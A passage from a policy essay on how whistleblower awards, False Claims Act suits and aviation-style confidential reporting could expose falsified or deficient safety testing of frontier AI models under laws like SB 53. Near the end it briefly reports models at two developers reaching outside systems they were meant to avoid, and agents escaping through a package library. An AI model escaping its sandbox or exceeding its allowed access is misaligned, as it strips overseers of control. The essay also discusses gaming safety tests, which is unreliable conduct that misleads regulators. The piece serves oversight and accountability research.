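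In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million, of which $350 million settled the civil claims. It admitted giving the FDA false dates for tests of how well drugs keep. The company was supposed to run those tests months apart but had run some on the same day or within a few days of each other. Thakur received about $48.6 million, roughly 21% of the federal government's share of the civil settlement.

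He waited almost eight years from his first message and six from filing the suit. The tip had an effect much sooner, when the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008. But in 2011 the agency let the company sell a generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor made at a different factory.

Thakur's information was also unusually easy to turn into a lawsuit over government spending, because federal health programs had bought the drugs and FDA approval had made them eligible for that spending. The FDA could also inspect the factories, whereas SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar power.

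### When a false safety test costs the government money

The federal government buys frontier models. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, although it had a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use. An insider could bring a qui tam suit against a developer that lied about testing to win such a contract or to be paid under it.

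Suppose the Defense Department pays a developer $60 million for a model. The contract requires the developer to test whether the model can be tricked into revealing military information, and to submit the results before each payment. The developer makes up the results. An engineer who has the logs can show that the developer made a false statement, that it used the statement to claim payment, and that the department had required real results.

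The two sides would still dispute the amount of damages. If the court decided that the government would never have bought the model, the whole $60 million could count as its loss, and tripling it would give $180 million. The engineer's share would be $27 million to $45 million if the department joined. But the company could argue that the model had worked and that the missing test reduced its value by only 5%. The loss would then be $3 million, which triples to $9 million, and her share would be $1.35 million to $2.25 million, which is still enough to interest a lawyer.

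**The contract does not mention the test.** If the developer publishes a false safety report about weapons risks, in violation of California law, and sends the Defense Department ordinary invoices, the engineer's lawsuit would have to meet the standard the Supreme Court set in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016).

The case began after a teenager, Yarushka Rivera, died following treatment at a mental health clinic in Massachusetts. Her parents learned that many of the staff who had treated her lacked the required licenses or supervision. They sued because the clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, without disclosing this. The Court agreed that a bill can be fraudulent because of what it leaves out, at least if it makes specific statements about the service that the omission makes misleading.

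The omission also has to be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. The Court called this a demanding standard. A contract that makes a rule a condition of payment helps the relator but does not prove materiality by itself. Evidence that the government usually refuses to pay over such breaches also helps. If the government knew about the breach and paid anyway, that is strong evidence the breach was not material.

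An invoice for "one year of access to the model" does not mention weapons tests, so it would be hard to call it a half-truth. The buyer may not care about the missing test either, since a military customer might want a model that is good at cyberattacks and could well have seen a higher score as a reason to buy.

Filing the sealed complaint could weaken the case, because the government then learns of the alleged fraud. If the Defense Department keeps using and paying for the model during a two-year review, the company will cite those payments as proof that the test didn't matter. The relator could answer that the government had only an allegation, not knowledge of fraud, or that the military had no substitute for the model. But the Justice Department usually wants the buying agency's support before it joins a suit, and an agency that depends on the model may not give it.

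In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. Triple damages on a $1 loss are $3. Even with the maximum penalty for a single false bill, the relator would get less than $10,000, too little for a lawyer to spend years on the case.

Penalties can add up when a company submits thousands of bills, but the Constitution limits them. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025) describes a health care suit in which 21,844 false claims caused about $2.8 million in damage. The relator asked for nearly $450 million, and the judge awarded about $16.5 million. The Justice Department also joins smaller suits. Among suits brought by experienced firms, Engstrom found that recoveries clustered around $630,000 and $6.3 million.

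The False Claims Act does not apply if no public money paid for the model, however dangerous the false report. That excludes claims about a model the company keeps in-house, or about the free biology model with the invented trial from the SEC example. A relator could try to argue that the company avoided a fine it owed the federal government, but courts generally do not count a fine that nobody has imposed. A fine for breaking SB 53 would also go to California, not the federal government.

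Federal money can also reach a developer through its customers. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sells electronic health records, paid $155 million to settle claims that it had cheated on a certification test. The software was supposed to look up any drug code in a complete database, but according to the government, the company had typed only the 16 codes that the test required into the program. Doctors who bought the software then claimed federal subsidies for using certified records, so the company had caused them to make false claims. The whistleblower who sued, a software technician who had worked for New York City, received about $30 million.

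A developer could do something similar by training a model on the questions in a required test. Suppose a hospital could bill Medicare for using an AI system only after the system had passed a safety test. If the developer had cheated on that test, an insider would have a strong case. Today few payments depend on a dangerous capability assessment. Congress or an agency could change that by making such an assessment a condition of federal purchases.

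A software suit can still take many years. Three other relators sued eClinicalWorks in 2018 over alleged security flaws. In *United States ex rel. Permenter v. eClinicalWorks, LLC*, the judge sanctioned the company in 2026 for withholding evidence, the fourth such sanction in the case. The relators had to fight for records that only the company held, as an AI insider might after losing access to the logs.

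As under securities law, a weak test would be a poor basis for a suit if the engineers sincerely believed in it. In 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed that a company's liability under the act depends on what the company actually believed.

States could fill part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, also have their own false claims acts, which allow private suits over state money. The Federal Bar Association's *Qui Tam News* (2026) reports that a speaker at a recent panel stressed the growing importance of these state laws. They apply only if the state has paid for something, a limit they share with the federal act.

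### The constitutional challenge

Some judges doubt that Congress can let private people sue on the government's behalf. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, accused her employer and several health insurers of exaggerating how sick their Medicare patients were to collect more money. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, dismissed the suit. She ruled that relators use enough government power to count as federal officers. The Constitution requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint such officers, and Zafirov had in effect appointed herself.

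On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed that ruling. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* explains that a relator is not an officer because an officer must hold a continuing position, and a relator's role ends with her case and she is paid at most once. The court did not decide whether qui tam suits take away the president's power to enforce the law, and sent that question back to Judge Mizelle.

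The Justice Department has defended the act, and no court other than Judge Mizelle's had ruled against it since her 2024 decision. But the department's habit of letting weak suits proceed may hurt its defense. Li argues that the act's constitutionality depends on the government's ability to control private suits, and that the government seldom uses this power. She proposes changing the law to give the department more reason to dismiss weak suits.

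Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about qui tam suits, one short of the four needed to hear a case. Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* reports that lawyers at the firm Sheppard thought the losing side would probably ask the Court to review Zafirov. The same issue is before two other appeals courts, including the Third Circuit, which has referred the Janssen case to mediation.

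The uncertainty has not discouraged relators, who had filed more than 780 suits by shortly after the middle of fiscal year 2026. But the Federal Bar Association notes that their lawyers now consider the constitutional risk when deciding whether to take a case. An insider at a California developer would probably sue in the Ninth Circuit, where judges do not have to follow the Zafirov decision. A Supreme Court ruling would bind those judges, however, and could come while her complaint was still under seal.

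## Confidential safety reporting in aviation

Unlike the SEC program and the False Claims Act, which pay insiders for evidence of wrongdoing, the main reporting system in American aviation pays nothing. It offers pilots, mechanics and others some protection when they report their own mistakes or hazards they have noticed. The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

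### Reporting to an agency that cannot punish

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

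The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. It soon asked NASA to take over the reports, because NASA does aviation research but has no power to penalize pilots or airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for most of it.

Suppose a pilot climbs 300 feet above her assigned altitude. She describes the mistake on a form and puts her name and contact details on a strip at the top. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone her with questions. NASA returns the date-stamped strip to her, removes anything that could identify her or others, and destroys the original. The most useful reports go into a public database.

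The FAA may still learn of the pilot's mistake from radar. Its rules forbid it to use her report against her, and the stamped strip proving she filed the report can spare her the penalty. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), she must have reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence. When the waiver applies, the FAA can still record the violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her license.

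"Inadvertent" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, found that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. A federal appeals court had illustrated the distinction in 1982 with the example of a spilled cup of coffee. Someone who turns suddenly and spills the coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who chooses to put the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they never meant it to fall.

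NASA's promise of anonymity does not cover crimes or accidents. Its analysts send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. A mechanic who used the form to report that her manager falsified an inspection record could therefore lose her anonymity.

### What the reports achieve

In 2025, NASA expected its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to receive about 126,000 reports that year. About 85% of reports came through airlines' own reporting systems, so most people had written to their employer first. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. In February 2026, pilots sent 69% of the 8,846 reports and mechanics sent 3%. Aircraft factory workers may also report, but NASA's monthly count has no separate category for them.

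When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. In 2023, for example, an alert led the FAA to discover that its pilot and controller charts showed planes circling in different directions at the same waiting point. The FAA arranged to correct the charts.

NASA cannot order changes, and its *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the reports are unverified. A report to ASRS is therefore a tip only if NASA passes it on to an authority that can investigate.

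Nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports cannot show whether flying has become safer, because that number also depends on how much people fly and how easily they can file. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the industry.

### Reporting within a company and protection from retaliation

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) operates inside airlines and repair companies. Typically, the company, its employees' union and the FAA sign an agreement, and employees then submit safety reports to the company. A committee with a member from each party reviews the reports, investigates where necessary and agrees on remedies such as retraining. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. The company may not use the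 report to discipline anyone, although it can still act on evidence it obtained independently.

If a report implicates a colleague, the committee can invite that person to file one too. A colleague who refuses may face an FAA investigation. Staying silent is therefore riskier once someone else has reported, which should discourage witnesses from waiting for one another to report first.

The committee excludes reckless conduct and knowing violations. It also excludes reports that involve crime, alcohol, drugs or intentional falsification, and the FAA can use those reports in full as evidence. An earlier version of the rules gave the example of a first officer who claimed to have inspected a plane before takeoff but had not checked the top of the wing for ice. The plane had to make an emergency landing. An AI developer that reported a test it had never run would be doing something similar.

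A committee can also be too lenient. In January 2006 a running engine killed a mechanic in El Paso. The two pilots involved reported the accident to their airline's program within a day, and the committee accepted the case. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) found that the FAA's committee member had once flown for the airline and later gave it confidential information from a complaint about the decision. Some committees had come to treat the program as an amnesty. The FAA has since tightened its definitions, and in January 2026 it began allowing one agreement to cover a whole corporation, according to the FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program to Support Corporate Safety Management Systems* (2026).

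Insiders who report deliberate wrongdoing need a different kind of protection. AIR21, a law passed in 2000, bars airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers from retaliating against employees who report suspected safety violations to the employer or the federal government. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)'s *Investigator's Desk Aid* (2026) lists falsified records among its examples of such violations. According to the FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program*, the FAA investigates the safety problem and OSHA investigates the retaliation.

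| System | Who receives the report | What the insider gets | Deliberate violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Anonymity; no fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation | No waiver; NASA refers crimes with the name attached |
| ASAP | The company, then a joint committee | No FAA action; no company discipline based on the report | Excluded |
| AIR21 | The employer or the federal government | A legal claim if the employer retaliates | Covered |

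AIR21 covers more people than California's AI law. It protects contractors' employees who do safety-sensitive work and people whose jobs a covered company could affect. A similar law for AI might protect the contracted evaluator who found the false score. But AIR21 gives employees only 90 days to file a retaliation complaint, and National Law Review notes that an administrative judge decides the case without a jury.

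Cases can also take years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina factory, filed an AIR21 complaint in 2017, alleging that the company had punished him for raising safety problems. He died by suicide in March 2024, before the judge had held a hearing.

### What Boeing employees knew about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed poor technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report but based it largely on Boeing's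 and the FAA's records.

According to the committee, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within 4 seconds, but the company did not give the FAA the test result. An AI developer that records a dangerous score and then describes its model as safe creates a similar problem.

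Some people who knew about problems had a duty to the regulator. The FAA lets certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, approve parts of a design on its behalf. Business Jet Traveler reports the committee's finding that in 2016 one representative asked inside Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. The representative did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to fix the problem.

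In November 2016, the Boeing 737 MAX's chief technical pilot saw MCAS behave unexpectedly in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The FAA did not receive the message until October 2019. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022.

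These people had the test result, the design concern and the message before either plane crashed, but as far as the committee could establish, none of them told the FAA in time. The 2016 question about faulty sensor data was an honest concern that someone could have reported to NASA. The other two cases involved withholding information from a regulator, which ASRS does not protect.

Telling the FAA might not have been enough, because the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Most insiders spoke up after the crashes. *Boeing Whistleblowers Testify Before Senate*, Rev's transcript of a 2024 hearing, names Ed Pierson among those who came forward. Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, had urged Boeing in June 2018 to halt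 production because of quality problems, and he told Congress about that warning in December 2019.

### How reports surged after the door-plug failure

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX 9 at 16,000 feet. The pilots landed safely in Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that the panel was missing four key bolts at takeoff, according to Fox Business' *One year after Boeing's door plug crisis, more work is needed*.

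The FAA received 11 whistleblower reports about Boeing in all of 2023. Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024) counts 126 from the day of the blowout to the end of May 2024, or about 26 a month, compared with about one a month in 2023. Boeing's internal reports also rose by 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with a year earlier, according to AVweb's *Boeing’s Annual Safety Report Reveals Surge In Employee Safety Concerns*.

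Reports increased 26-fold, but production cannot have become 26 times worse overnight. Boeing had started urging staff to report problems, and the accident made it more likely that someone would listen. AirlineGeeks' *‘Not a One-Year Project:’ FAA Vows to Continue Boeing Scrutiny* (2025) quotes FAA chief Mike Whitaker calling the surge "encouraging". But employees had probably known about some of the reported problems for years.

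The 11 reports in 2023 were therefore a poor indicator of conditions in the factories. At a Senate hearing in June 2024, a senator cited news reports that an FAA audit after the accident had found 97 breaches of FAA standards at Boeing and 21 at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, according to Roll Call's *FAA’s Whitaker says agency too hands off on Boeing* (2024). The new reports also did not mean that staff felt safe. That same month, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *PSI Majority Staff Memorandum* (2024) concluded that Boeing did too little to deter retaliation.

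Similarly, an authority that receives almost no tips about AI testing may receive many in the weeks after a serious accident, too late to prevent it.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was on a designated route beneath the path of planes landing on one of the runways. In places, the route allowed only about 75 feet of vertical separation between helicopters and landing planes.

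The authorities had received the warnings, unlike Boeing's test result. In its preliminary report in March 2025, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. That is about two a month, or one for every 11,000 airline takeoffs and landings.

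The NTSB also examined voluntary reports and FAA data going back to 2011. It found that at least once a month, on average, an airliner's pilots had received a collision-avoidance alert to climb or descend because of a helicopter. So pilots and controllers had reported the right hazard, some through the kind of program described here.

Each encounter ended with a safe landing, so no single report looked like an emergency. The reports had to be considered together, and the FAA did not do that for this route. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the agency could have used its data at any time to see the trend. The inspector general had similarly criticized the FAA in 2009 for not analyzing ASAP reports for national trends.

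Controllers had also proposed changes, including marking danger spots on helicopter charts, but the FAA did not adopt them. In January 2026 the NTSB concluded that the FAA had put the route too close to the landing path and failed to review it regularly or act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The FAA restricted the route within weeks of the collision, so it could have acted earlier.

More protection or rewards for reporters would not have fixed this, because NASA can send an alert but the FAA decides whether to act on it. The recipient of an alert may also have approved the arrangement that caused the hazard, as the FAA had approved the helicopter route.

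### Which AI testing failures resemble honest error

Of the six kinds of deficient testing, tests of the wrong version and weak attempts are most like a pilot's mistake. They are poorly suited to whistleblower tips because the people involved rarely see a breach, but people can file a hazard report without seeing one.

In the earlier example, a company tested its June 1 checkpoint but released the June 25 one. The engineer who discovers the mismatch could describe it without accusing anyone, and the organization receiving her report could then alert every developer to compare the identifiers of the tested and final checkpoints before release. The mismatched charts in 2023 were the same kind of problem, because pilots and controllers were each following the chart they had.

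Whether a reporting program would protect someone who ran a weak AI test depends on its exact rule. An engineer who allows a model one try instead of fifty has made a choice, so a rule like ASRS's might deny her a waiver. A rule like ASAP's, which excludes reckless conduct and knowing violations, would protect her if she sincerely thought one try was enough.

A shortened test could be either a hazard to report or a deliberate violation. A team that ran out of time and said so has a hazard to share, perhaps that biology trials never fit the launch schedule. A manager who knowingly broke the framework's promise of a three-week test should not escape a penalty by reporting it. The same distinction applies to skipped tests, since someone may forget one. Falsified results and knowingly selective reports should go to the Attorney General, and an honest colleague who reveals them needs protection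 like AIR21's.

Aviation's main incentive for reporting would not transfer directly to AI. Pilots report partly to protect their licenses, but SB 53 fines companies rather than individual engineers, so the authorities have no fine to waive for an engineer who reports. Engineers fear their employers more than the authorities, so ASAP's limit on company discipline is the more useful model.

Companies would need an incentive to report too. The FAA generally forgoes enforcement when a company finds its own violation, discloses it and fixes it promptly. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) describes this policy for aircraft manufacturers. California's law already exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a company may lose that exemption if it discovers its safety report is wrong and doesn't correct it. The state could give companies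 a short period to report the mistake, rerun the test and correct the report without a fine.

The best reason to build such a system may be that companies share hazards. By May 2026, models at both Anthropic and OpenAI had reached outside systems they were supposed to stay away from, and neither company told the public until July. If either had understood its incident sooner and shared the details, the other could have checked its test environments, just as TWA's pilots could have been more careful if they had heard about the earlier near miss. A reporting system would only help, though, once someone had recognized the incident.

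Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where one pilot's altitude mistake is hard to pick out among 10,000 reports a month. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so in the summer of 2026, a report about hundreds of agents escaping through a package library would have identified OpenAI. Removing enough detail to hide the company might also remove what other developers needed to know. The system could share sensitive details only with other developers' security staff, or it could hold reports for a few months and publish them in groups, which would delay warnings.

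### Who could play NASA's part

The organization would need to understand AI testing, have no role in enforcing the law, and be able to keep the names of people who report to it secret. NASA meets the last two conditions. It also runs a confidential reporting system for railroads, which was expected to receive about 4,000 reports in 2025 and costs roughly as much as the aviation system. That is about $750 a report, which suggests a small AI system would be affordable but not cheap per report. NASA would have to hire new analysts, because its current ones are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.

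The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has more relevant expertise than NASA and does not enforce the state AI laws. Developers' staff might still hesitate to trust it, because the department enforces export controls on AI chips and the center needs good relations with developers to get access to their models.

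METR has the expertise, and researchers would probably find it easier to trust. However, it negotiates its access with the companies its informants would report on, and as a private group it has no legal privilege to protect its files from a court order. Like NASA, it could destroy the original reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that the largest developers fund, could pass warnings between companies, but an employee would have little reason to tell it about her own employer.

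NASA could receive the reports and remove the names, and the Commerce Department's specialists could then analyze them. NASA's staff would need training to recognize which technical details identify a company. The organization that receives alerts would also have to answer them in writing by a deadline, or they could pile up as they did in Washington.

Neither agency could promise immunity under state law. California, New York and Illinois would each have to bar their attorney general from using the reports, much as the FAA's rules restrict its own use of safety reports, unless Congress imposed the bar itself. Lawmakers would also need to protect reporting engineers from trade secrets claims. The federal immunity for confidential reports to government officials applies when someone reports a suspected violation of law, and an engineer describing an honest mistake may not suspect one.

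## Designing a tip system for AI testing laws

A confidential system like NASA's could collect reports of honest mistakes, but someone who knows that a company falsified a test has to tell an authority that can punish the company. California's Attorney General has that power, though the state doesn't pay for tips. Paying would probably bring in more tips, both good and bad. The argument for relying on insiders assumes that a regulator can tell them apart and act on the good ones.

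### How large an award would have to be

SB 53 offers no awards. If the Legislature adopted the SEC's formula, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalty, the award for a single violation would be at most $100,000 at the 10% rate and $300,000 at the 30% rate, because penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such statutes, cites self-reported data that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. A $300,000 award would equal about six and a half months of that pay.

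Suppose an engineer is certain to lose $2 million in shares if she reports. A guaranteed 30% award would cover her loss only if the penalty reached $6.7 million. If she had a one-in-ten chance of receiving the award, the penalty would have to reach $67 million for the expected award to cover her loss. California could impose that much only by proving 67 separate violations.

Few insiders face a certain loss. After Daniel Kokotajlo put his shares at risk, OpenAI told former staff that it had not canceled any vested shares and would not cancel any, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $100,000. A certain award of 30% would offset that loss if the penalty were about $330,000. If the chance of an award were one in ten, the penalty would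 have to be about $3.3 million.

These figures are too low for someone with most of her wealth in one company. The shares Kokotajlo put at risk made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and few people would treat a 5% chance of losing that much as if it were a $100,000 bill. Economists often model such caution by assuming that equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally. If the engineer has $2.35 million in total and $2 million of it is at risk, the smallest certain award *A* that makes reporting worthwhile satisfies this equation, in millions of dollars:

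0.95 × ln(2.35 + *A*) + 0.05 × ln(0.35 + *A*) = ln(2.35)

The award has to be about $190,000, nearly twice the expected loss. It has to be about $3.3 million if the whistleblower has only a one-in-ten chance of receiving it.

| What she risks | Penalty needed if a 30% award is certain | Penalty needed if she has a 1-in-10 chance of the award |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of $2 million | $6.7 million | $67 million |
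| 5% chance of losing $2 million, at expected value | $0.33 million | $3.3 million |
| 5% chance of losing $2 million, when that is 85% of her wealth | $0.63 million | $11 million |

With penalties capped at $1 million, the award is large enough only when the loss is unlikely and the award is nearly certain. The table also leaves out lost salary and shares she had yet to earn.

### Paying more than a share of the fine

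Larger fines would help by allowing larger awards. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, and a 10% award would be $120 million. But the EU pays no awards, and one that large would make it easy for the company's lawyers to attack the witness's motives.

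A newer American model is the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed in 2026. It would pay people who report illegal exports, such as smuggled advanced AI chips, 10% to 30% of the fines collected. A brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, describes the program as modeled on the SEC's and likely to pay for itself. Senator Warner's office (2026), which represents one of the bill's two sponsors, said export fines would go into a fund that covers both the awards and the cost of running the program.

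The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared three other chip bills for the annual defense package, but not this one. Like the AI whistleblower bill, it will lapse unless it passes by early January.

Percentage-based awards suit smuggling cases better than false safety reports, because an export fine can reach twice the value of the illegal sale. A $100 million shipment could bring a fine of $200 million and an award of $20 million to $60 million. A false safety report has no sale price to multiply. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version would pay only when the collected fine exceeds $1 million. If California copied that rule, it would disqualify every case with a single violation. The Senate version's eligibility clause sets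 no minimum.

Like the SEC's rules, the Senate bill also restricts awards for compliance staff and internal auditors, with a similar 120-day exception. In an AI law, such wording might also exclude embedded evaluators, and the company might already have released the model by the time the 120 days have passed.

Some outsiders should also qualify for awards. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the research firm TechInsights noticed that a Huawei chip appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC told the American authorities only after hearing from TechInsights, and by then millions of chips had shipped. The Senate bill would accept information from a person's own analysis, so an analyst who made such a discovery could claim an award. Someone who tested a released AI model and found an ability that the company had denied in its report would be in a similar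 position. But the bill would pay only individuals. Ganz and Koch recommend drafting AI whistleblower laws to cover "persons", which in law includes organizations, so that a nonprofit evaluator would also qualify.

A fixed award would not depend on the fine. California could pay, say, $2 million to the first person whose information proves a materially false statement about a dangerous capability assessment. It could pay once it had confirmed the breach, before collecting any penalty. This would raise a whistleblower's chance of being paid, which matters as much as the amount. To break even, an engineer who is certain to lose $2 million needs an award of $20 million if her chance of getting it is one in ten, but only $4 million if her chance is one in two.

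The fines could not pay for such awards, because the state would lose at least $1 million on every case with one violation. New York already charges large developers for the cost of its new AI office, and California could charge them for an award fund. Charging five companies $1 million a year each would cover two or three awards annually, and the charge would be small for businesses with revenue above $500 million. The state should refuse awards to anyone who planned the breach, since a manager could otherwise falsify a test and then collect an award for reporting it. A junior engineer who followed orders should still qualify, perhaps for less, because she may be the only other witness.

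### Whether money discourages people of conscience

Several AI insiders have spoken up even though it harmed them and they had no prospect of a reward. An award might make such people less willing to report if they thought others would see them as mercenary.

In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees. They described illegal conduct at work to the employees and varied the legal incentives for reporting it, including awards, protection from retaliation and a duty to report. When people found the conduct morally offensive, awards were often unnecessary and sometimes made them less willing to report. Awards had more influence when the conduct did not trouble people much.

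Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could expose lawbreaking that benefited their firm at other people's expense. Rewards made participants considerably more likely to report, and did not substantially weaken the influence of expected approval or disapproval from others. The experiment is better evidence about behavior than Feldman and Lobel's study, which asked people what they would do, because its participants made choices with real money. But laboratory sums are small, and participants did not risk their careers.

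The experiments suggest that fears that awards will drive honest people away are probably exaggerated, at least when the award is substantial. Small payments may be riskier. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini found that students collecting door to door for charity raised less when they received 1% of the donations than when they were unpaid. Fundraising is quite different from reporting an employer, but an award of a few thousand dollars would do little to offset losing shares anyway. The state could also let people decline the money or give it to charity.

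Most employees would probably be outraged by a falsified bioweapons test, so an award may do least to encourage reports of one, except by covering the reporter's losses. Few would be outraged by a test that allowed one try instead of fifty, so an award might do more to encourage a report, but a regulator would find that claim harder to verify. Paying for tips about all kinds of deficient testing would therefore attract many that the state could not easily verify.

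Butler and colleagues also found that the prospect of public judgment reduced reporting when the public knew little about the harm and increased it when the public knew more. Outsiders rarely understand what a skipped assessment might lead to, so an AI whistleblower probably has more to fear from publicity than someone who exposes a poisoned water supply. A promise of confidentiality could matter more to her than a larger award.

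### Telling real tips from false ones

Suppose an office receives 1,000 tips in a year and 20 of them describe real breaches. Its staff pass 80% of the real tips and 10% of the rest to investigators. Investigators get 16 real leads and 98 false ones, so only 14% of the 114 leads are real. If each lead takes one person two weeks to check, that person would need about four and a half years to check one year's leads.

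fraction of leads that are real = (real tips × catch rate) ÷ (real tips × catch rate + false tips × wrong-pass rate)

Because false tips far outnumber real ones, passing fewer false tips to investigators helps much more than catching more real ones. If the office asked for documents and wrongly passed only 1% of false tips, investigators would receive about 26 leads, 62% of them real, and could check them all in about a year.

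The most useful evidence pairs a public claim with an internal record that contradicts it, such as the log behind a falsified score or the message waiving a promised test. A tip form could have fields for each record's name and date, the test run's identifier and the checkpoint tested. A person who had never worked with the company's systems would struggle to fill in these fields.

Requiring documents would screen out some honest people who cannot or dare not provide them. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, investigators would receive about 20 leads, half of them real, and would miss 10 breaches instead of 4. The office could avoid much of this drop by accepting the names and locations of records in place of copies, and by giving undocumented tips a slower second review.

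It would also help to check who sent the tip. Jasmine Wang estimated that the petition's 1,386 signers made up 8% to 10% of frontier laboratory staff. That implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 staff, so most of the 1,000 tips would come from the public. If 100 came from confirmed insiders, including all 20 real ones, even the looser screen would give investigators 16 real leads and 8 false ones, without anyone having to provide a document. A lawyer could confirm an anonymous tipster's job, as lawyers already check the identity of anonymous SEC tipsters. Outsiders such as the Midas Project, which worked from published documents, would need a separate queue.

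### Trade secrets and proof

Test logs can reveal how a company builds and tests its models, and a transcript from a biology test may contain dangerous information. Federal law protects a confidential report that contains trade secrets, but an insider may reasonably wonder who else will see it. Reports that covered employees make under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, but the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

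An insider could give the state a way to check a record without handing it over. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one digit in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a detailed log from its hash. The engineer who logged a score of 62% could send the Attorney General the hash of the finished log. If investigators later obtained the log from the company and its hash matched, they would know that nobody had changed it since she reported. If it did not match, either someone had altered the log or she had hashed a different file, and investigators could ask for backups.

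A matching hash would not prove that the company misled anyone, and computing one on a work computer might leave a trace. If only three people knew of the log, requesting it by name would cast suspicion on them. Investigators could instead request the records of every test run from that month. California's Attorney General can demand such records under general state law, even though SB 53 contains no inspection power.

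### Tips that AI systems write

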